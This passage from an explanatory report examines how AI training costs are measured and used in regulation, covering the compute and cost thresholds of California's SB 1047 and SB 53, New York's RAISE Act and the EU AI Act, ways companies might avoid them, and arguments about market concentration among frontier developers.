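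Some estimates at the time were much lower. Mowshowitz cites a rough calculation by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older A100s. At $2 an hour, H100s would have to run at 80 percent of their 16-bit peak to reach $70 million, well above what large training runs achieve. A less precise number format would narrow the gap. For 8-bit training, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.513 × 10^15 operations per second, which lowers the cost to between $92 million and $105 million. Since SB 1047 counted operations equally at any precision, a developer near the cost threshold might have avoided the law by switching to a less precise format.

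Because a model had to meet both conditions, the smallest training run that the bill covered was

the larger of 10^26 operations and ($100 million ÷ price per operation)

Chip performance per dollar has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year. If rental prices per operation fell at the same rate, the cost of 10^26 operations would drop from $140 million to $160 million to $100 million in 10 to 14 months. Inflation would not delay this, because the bill adjusted its dollar threshold for inflation and Epoch measures the improvement in constant dollars. After that, the dollar threshold alone would determine which runs were covered, and the smallest covered run would grow by 49 percent a year, to 3.3 × 10^26 operations after three years and 7.3 × 10^26 after five.

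The agency could have done little about it. Raising the compute threshold far enough would still have exempted more models, but lowering it would not have covered any more, since smaller runs would still have cost too little. The Assembly committee foresaw this in June 2024, noting in its analysis that the legislature might have to change the dollar threshold if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous. The fine-tuning rule would have lasted longer because its thresholds work out at 33 cents per 10^18 operations, against $1 for a new model. At the same rate of decline, prices would take another two years and nine months to fall that far.

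Rental prices did not fall steadily. The factor of 1.49 is based on chip purchase prices, and even that improvement was uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Rents also depend on demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40 percent rise in H100 rental prices as demand for AI services surged. According to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, the price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the March price, 10^26 operations on H100s at 16-bit precision still cost well over $100 million almost two years after the June amendment, so the compute condition would still have been the harder one to meet.

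The "average market price of cloud compute" is also open to interpretation. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median on-demand price in November 2026 at $1.60 an hour for chips released from 2020 to 2023 and $5.45 for newer ones. Each group mixes fast and slow chips, so neither median gives a price per operation. SB 1047 did not specify which chips, contract lengths or providers to average, so a developer whose training cost was close to $100 million could have picked a favorable combination and argued that it was reasonable.

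### More models over a fixed line

Rising spending pushes more models over any fixed threshold, whatever happens to prices. The cost of training frontier models, measured at cloud prices, grew by a factor of 2.5 a year up to 2023. At that rate, a developer that spends a tenth as much as the leader reaches a given dollar amount two and a half years later. For a compute threshold, the delay is about 17 months, because the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. Adjusting a dollar threshold for inflation by a few percent a year makes almost no difference. By mid-2025, the estimated training cost of Grok 4 was almost five times SB 1047's dollar threshold.

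Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the law. If models become dangerous at some absolute level of ability, the law should cover every model that reaches it. If the aim is to watch only the few most advanced developers, the threshold has to rise as fast as their spending. The Assembly committee recognized that the threshold might prove too high or too low. It thought better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. It also thought models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, leaving the regulator with too much paperwork about them while others trained models a thousand times larger.

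### What to count, and how to cheat

SB 1047 left it unclear which computing counts as training a model. This matters because developers can move work out of whatever category the law measures. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for the accounting:

1. Count all the computing and technical costs that went into developing the model, including discarded versions and the training of other models used to teach it.
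2. Leave out free, openly available models and data from other developers.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering abusive images from the training data.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require itemized reports that an auditor can check.
6. Use separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the law.
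7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

A developer that pays to use another company's model may not know how much computing its requests consumed. In their principle on estimates, Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the amount from the market value of compute, and they cite Epoch's work by Cottier and colleagues among their sources. The definition of cost that Casper and colleagues use differs from all of Epoch's measures because it excludes staff and hardware purchases but includes training data.

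The proposal for separate thresholds would apply the law to a developer that passes either the cost or the compute threshold, whereas SB 1047 required both. Machine-generated training data takes a lot of computing but costs little, while data written by people costs a lot and takes no computing. If the law requires both thresholds, a developer can avoid it by shifting from one kind of data to the other to stay under one of them. Separate thresholds would prevent this, but would also make the law apply more widely.

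Companies could also exploit the exemptions. A company could openly release a half-finished model, then build on it and leave out the cost of the earlier work. Casper and colleagues would therefore count anything the same developer had released in roughly the previous six months. They also treat formal partners as a single developer, to stop companies from splitting a project between them. The exemption for safety work is harder to police because much of that work also makes a model more useful. Developers would have to justify each exemption they claim in a form that an auditor could check.

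The main dispute is over whether to count only the final training run. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, favors a narrow count that leaves out discarded branches and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues reply that this would let developers hide much of their work. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a cost of less than $6 million for its model V3 but left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs it used to train V3. They don't estimate R1's cost, so the example doesn't show how much the reported figure left out.

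Judging by Epoch's figures for R&D compute, counting only final training runs could miss much of a developer's spending. A developer that spends $100 million on final runs would spend about $1 billion on research and training if it divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, or about $440 million if it followed MiniMax's pattern. Part of that money pays for other products, so a law about individual models would need a rule for dividing up the cost of shared experiments. Casper and colleagues accept that some of these cases will remain ambiguous.

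The narrow count can also be defended in principle, because a failed experiment costs money but does not make the released model more capable. If two companies train identical models, the risk to the public is the same even if one company spent ten times as much on failed experiments. This argument is convincing for failed experiments but not for a teacher model like R1, whose abilities pass into the final product. Counting all work whose output went into the model, but not abandoned work, would close the worst loophole and be easier to audit than a full count.

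### From the cost of a model to the size of a company

In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The bill that followed still kept the compute threshold but dropped the one based on training cost.

Wiener's SB 53 at first used only a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed adding a condition of $100 million in annual revenue, to protect smaller startups. By September the figure was $500 million, and the committee's second analysis of *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about it and report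 serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Newsom signed the bill that month as the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Only the legislature can change the thresholds, though a state department will recommend updates every year from 2027.

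New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that, like SB 1047, set thresholds of both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on such models. To address the DeepSeek problem, it also covered cheaper models that a developer had trained on the outputs of a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that amendments replace the spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

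Revenue is a *company-level threshold*, which depends on the developer rather than on a single model. It avoids most of the difficulties described above because a company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, accountants already audit the figure, and nobody has to agree on the price of a chip-hour. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not how dangerous its models are. A startup with billions from investors but no revenue could train one of the world's largest models and face only the lighter duties.

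The European Union's AI Act uses a lower compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which cost only $14 to $16 million at $2 per H100-hour. GPT-4 exceeds that threshold. The July analysis of SB 53 quotes a California expert group on the other criteria that the EU's regulator may consider, including the estimated cost of training, test results and the number of users. Cost can therefore count as evidence about a model, but it does not trigger the law by itself.

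A law could also use a company's total spending on research and development. It would then not need to divide shared experiments among models, and it would cover a rich startup without revenue. By Epoch's figures, a threshold of $1 billion a year in R&D compute would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but neither MiniMax nor Z.ai. Such a threshold might miss companies that copy the leaders. Denain and Wu note that a developer that learns from others what works can skip much of the experimentation and so could build a similar model for far less. Their evidence is mixed, since MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not.

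Company-level thresholds also go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A threshold of $500 million in total computing costs, including the cost of serving customers, would have exempted Anthropic in 2023, but by the third quarter of 2026 the company was spending that much every five days.

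## Training cost and market concentration

Epoch's figures are also used in arguments about how many companies will be able to build leading AI models. Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest training runs will cost a billion dollars, and conclude that frontier development will be concentrated among the few large companies and government institutions that can pay for them.

Cottier and colleagues present this concentration as a tradeoff. A few developers may coordinate on responsible development more easily than dozens would. But fewer perspectives would shape the technology, with universities largely shut out, and the public might have little oversight. Cottier and colleagues do not say which effect matters more, and their data on training costs could not settle the question because they don't measure how developers behave.

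The argument also needs a premise that the cost data do not supply, namely that costs grow faster than the money available to pay them. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, address this directly. Training is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many customers it has, while answering each request is cheap. Put roughly,

number of developers a market can support ≈ revenue left after serving customers ÷ fixed cost of keeping up

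If the market stayed the same size, rising training costs would reduce the number of developers and push the industry towards natural monopoly. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

Revenue at the leading companies has so far kept up with training costs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew tenfold in 2025, then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. All of Epoch's growth rates for training costs are far lower. The market may have grown enough to support many developers, but most of the revenue goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what those two companies earn from AI.

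Korinek and Vipra used Epoch's cost of $130 million for Gemini Ultra and the growth rate of 3.09 times a year from its 2023 study. They wrote that simple extrapolation might lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade, but their own inputs give about $350 billion at the end of 2030. Starting from GPT-4's cost of $40 million and growing 2.4 times a year gives about $37 billion by the same date. Even a $37 billion cost would exclude almost every organization, so the case for market concentration does not depend on the larger estimate.

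### Which cost keeps newcomers out

Cottier and colleagues prefer acquisition cost for judging barriers to entry, and by that measure GPT-4 cost $800 million. If acquisition cost grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach about $26 billion by the start of 2027, when the amortized cost would be about $1.1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center, including buildings, costs $38 billion up front.

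A newcomer can rent chips instead of buying them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Renting the chips for GPT-4's final training run would have cost about $78 million, which a well-funded startup could raise. The amortized figure of $40 million is the least relevant to a newcomer, because it describes a company that already has the chips. Depending on the measure, GPT-4's cost can be used to argue that only the largest companies can compete or that many can.

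Rented chips are not always available either. During the 2023 shortage, developers waited months for them. FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, cites one developer who told reporters that access was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. It also quotes an internal document in which a cloud company admitted that it could not serve startups that needed many chips for a short time but could not sign long contracts. For those startups, the length of the commitment was as much an obstacle as the hourly price.

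Anthropic has promised to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, but they are also its investors, customers and competitors, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first. To depend on them less, it has begun leasing data centers through other partners, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

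Few newcomers could sign contracts like these, but investors will lend well beyond a company's current income. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the program, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Anthropic was already a leading developer by then, so this is weak evidence of what lenders would offer an unknown company.

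The best example of fast entry is xAI. Korinek and Vipra note that its Grok-2 model reached the top three on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of the company's founding, and conclude that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. That condition is hard to meet, and xAI had Elon Musk's backing. Since then the company, now part of SpaceX, has agreed to rent all of its first large data center and part of a second to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

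### What competition authorities concluded

Competition authorities have focused on who controls the chips. The FTC's staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested about $24 billion. The agreements require the developers to spend much of that money on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff concluded that the partnerships could make computing and skilled workers harder for other developers to obtain, make it costly for OpenAI and Anthropic to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers they compete with. The staff did not present their findings as a legal or economic analysis, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

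The FTC's staff relied on a 2024 interview with Dario Amodei for the cost of training. They wrote that then-current models cost close to $1 billion, but in the passage they quote, Amodei was describing models still in training. The highest estimate for a model already released was the AI Index's $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The error barely affects the staff's argument, because a cloud company that controls scarce chips can hold back a rival whether a training run costs $200 million or $1 billion.

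Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had similar concerns. According to Korinek and Vipra, it warned in 2024 that companies controlling critical inputs might restrict access to them, that firms already strong in consumer or business markets could distort competition in AI models, and that partnerships could extend existing dominance. The CMA then opened inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, but it had closed all three by the time the FTC's study came out in January 2025. The FTC produced that study under the Biden administration, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) calls its significance under President Trump uncertain.

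### Spending by the leading companies

Company-wide spending has grown even faster than the cost of single training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, now nearly $10 billion a quarter, has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

These totals overstate the barrier to entry because they include the cost of serving customers, which a newcomer without customers does not have. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving customers, and the other half went to research and training. Epoch AI uses press reports of Anthropic's finances to estimate its costs that year at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers.

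Epoch has also estimated how much computing capacity the leading developers had at the end of 2025, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
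| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five companies had about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. No company dominated, since the largest of the five had less than three times as much as the smallest. The rest of the world's capacity went to other developers and other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

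The leading AI companies' share of the world's computing capacity may rise quickly. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025 and the world's about threefold. In a simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of world capacity and keep growing at the faster rate, reaching 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Epoch does not offer this as a forecast, and it doubts that computing capacity can keep growing at such rates unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

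### The case against concentration

The market has proved more open than many expected. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on the leaderboard, and users comparing answers from the first- and fourth-ranked models preferred the leader's only 58 percent of the time. Competition also lowered prices. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4's output by 92 percent in under 20 months.

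The most famous cheap model is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its technical report gives the cost as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. By the same measure, GPT-4 had cost fourteen times as much, and V3 was the better model. But the figure excludes the cost of R1, staff and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which themselves cost far more than $6 million. Even at $30,600 each, the price Epoch's method gives for GPT-4's older chips, they would have cost $63 million.

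The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai are better evidence, because the yearly bills that Denain and Wu took from them, $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, cover all the computing the companies rented for research and training. A company can therefore develop competitive models for a few percent of what OpenAI spends. It is less certain that it can profit from them, and investors pay most of the expenses at both companies. MiniMax had expenses of $314 million and revenue of $53 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $312 million and earned $27 million in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI.

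Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also close behind the leaders. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. This comparison excludes models that companies keep for internal use, so the gap to the true frontier may be greater.

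Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. People sometimes cite falling prices as evidence that anyone can compete, but this estimate does not measure the cost of training, and it applies to a fixed level of performance while the frontier keeps moving. Cheaper use can also increase total spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that demand has grown faster than costs have fallen, and that the largest cloud companies are expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026.

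### Followers and leaders

The main reply to the evidence from low-cost rivals is that their low costs depend on the leaders' spending. Denain and Wu write that followers can read publications and hear rumors, study how a leading model behaves, or train their own models on its answers. Simply knowing that something is possible also saves followers from exploring dead ends. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for training.

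The short lag of open-weight models supports this reply. If frontier training costs grow threefold a year, matching the frontier of three months ago should cost about three quarters as much as matching today's. That saving is too small to explain why followers spend so much less than the leaders. Followers must also be saving on experiments, using their chips more efficiently or learning from others' work. Denain and Wu's spending data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

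If the reply is right, capable models can spread widely while only a few companies build the most advanced ones. Customers would have many cheap models to choose from, which would limit what the leaders could charge for all but their newest models. A few companies would still decide what gets built first and how carefully they test it, and those decisions worried Cottier and colleagues. Followers could also fall further behind. Korinek and Vipra note that leading developers have published much less about their methods since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, which makes catching up harder. They also expect developers with better models to use them to build the next ones faster, so a small lead could grow.

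### Remedies

Public computing is the most direct remedy for high training costs. California's SB 53 would create a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, but this provision takes effect only if the state funds it. Korinek and Vipra suggest that a similar federal program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, could help keep AI researchers at universities. In 2022, 73 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry, up from 21 percent in 2004.

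Such a program's budget would determine what it could achieve. At $2 an hour for an H100, a training run the size of GPT-4's would cost about $30 million, which a state could afford. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million, and a one-gigawatt data center would cost California tens of billions. Public computing could let academics study large models and train specialized ones, so that a wider range of people understand the technology, but it is unlikely to create a public competitor at the frontier.

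If scarce rented chips are the obstacle, competition enforcement is a better fit. Korinek and Vipra propose closer scrutiny of exclusive cloud contracts and stronger powers to block acquisitions. AI companies might also have to serve all customers on equal terms, as electricity companies do. Governments could help followers directly by requiring developers to share research results. That would reduce the cost of catching up, but also the reward for funding the original experiments.

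Safety rules may work against these remedies. Korinek and Vipra warn that the documentation and risk management required by the EU's AI Act could burden small companies most, though its transparency rules might help them learn from larger rivals. The worry is reasonable, because much compliance work costs the same whatever a company's size. A cost of $5 million a year, for example, would equal 3.5 percent of MiniMax's research computing bill but only 0.1 percent of OpenAI's. A revenue threshold like California's largely removes this disadvantage.

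Setting a threshold cannot resolve the disagreement over open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights is one of the most effective ways to help smaller competitors, but Korinek and Vipra argue that this would no longer be feasible for models that pose severe risks. They also expect fierce competition to tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and accept that governments may have to give up some competition to prevent serious harm.
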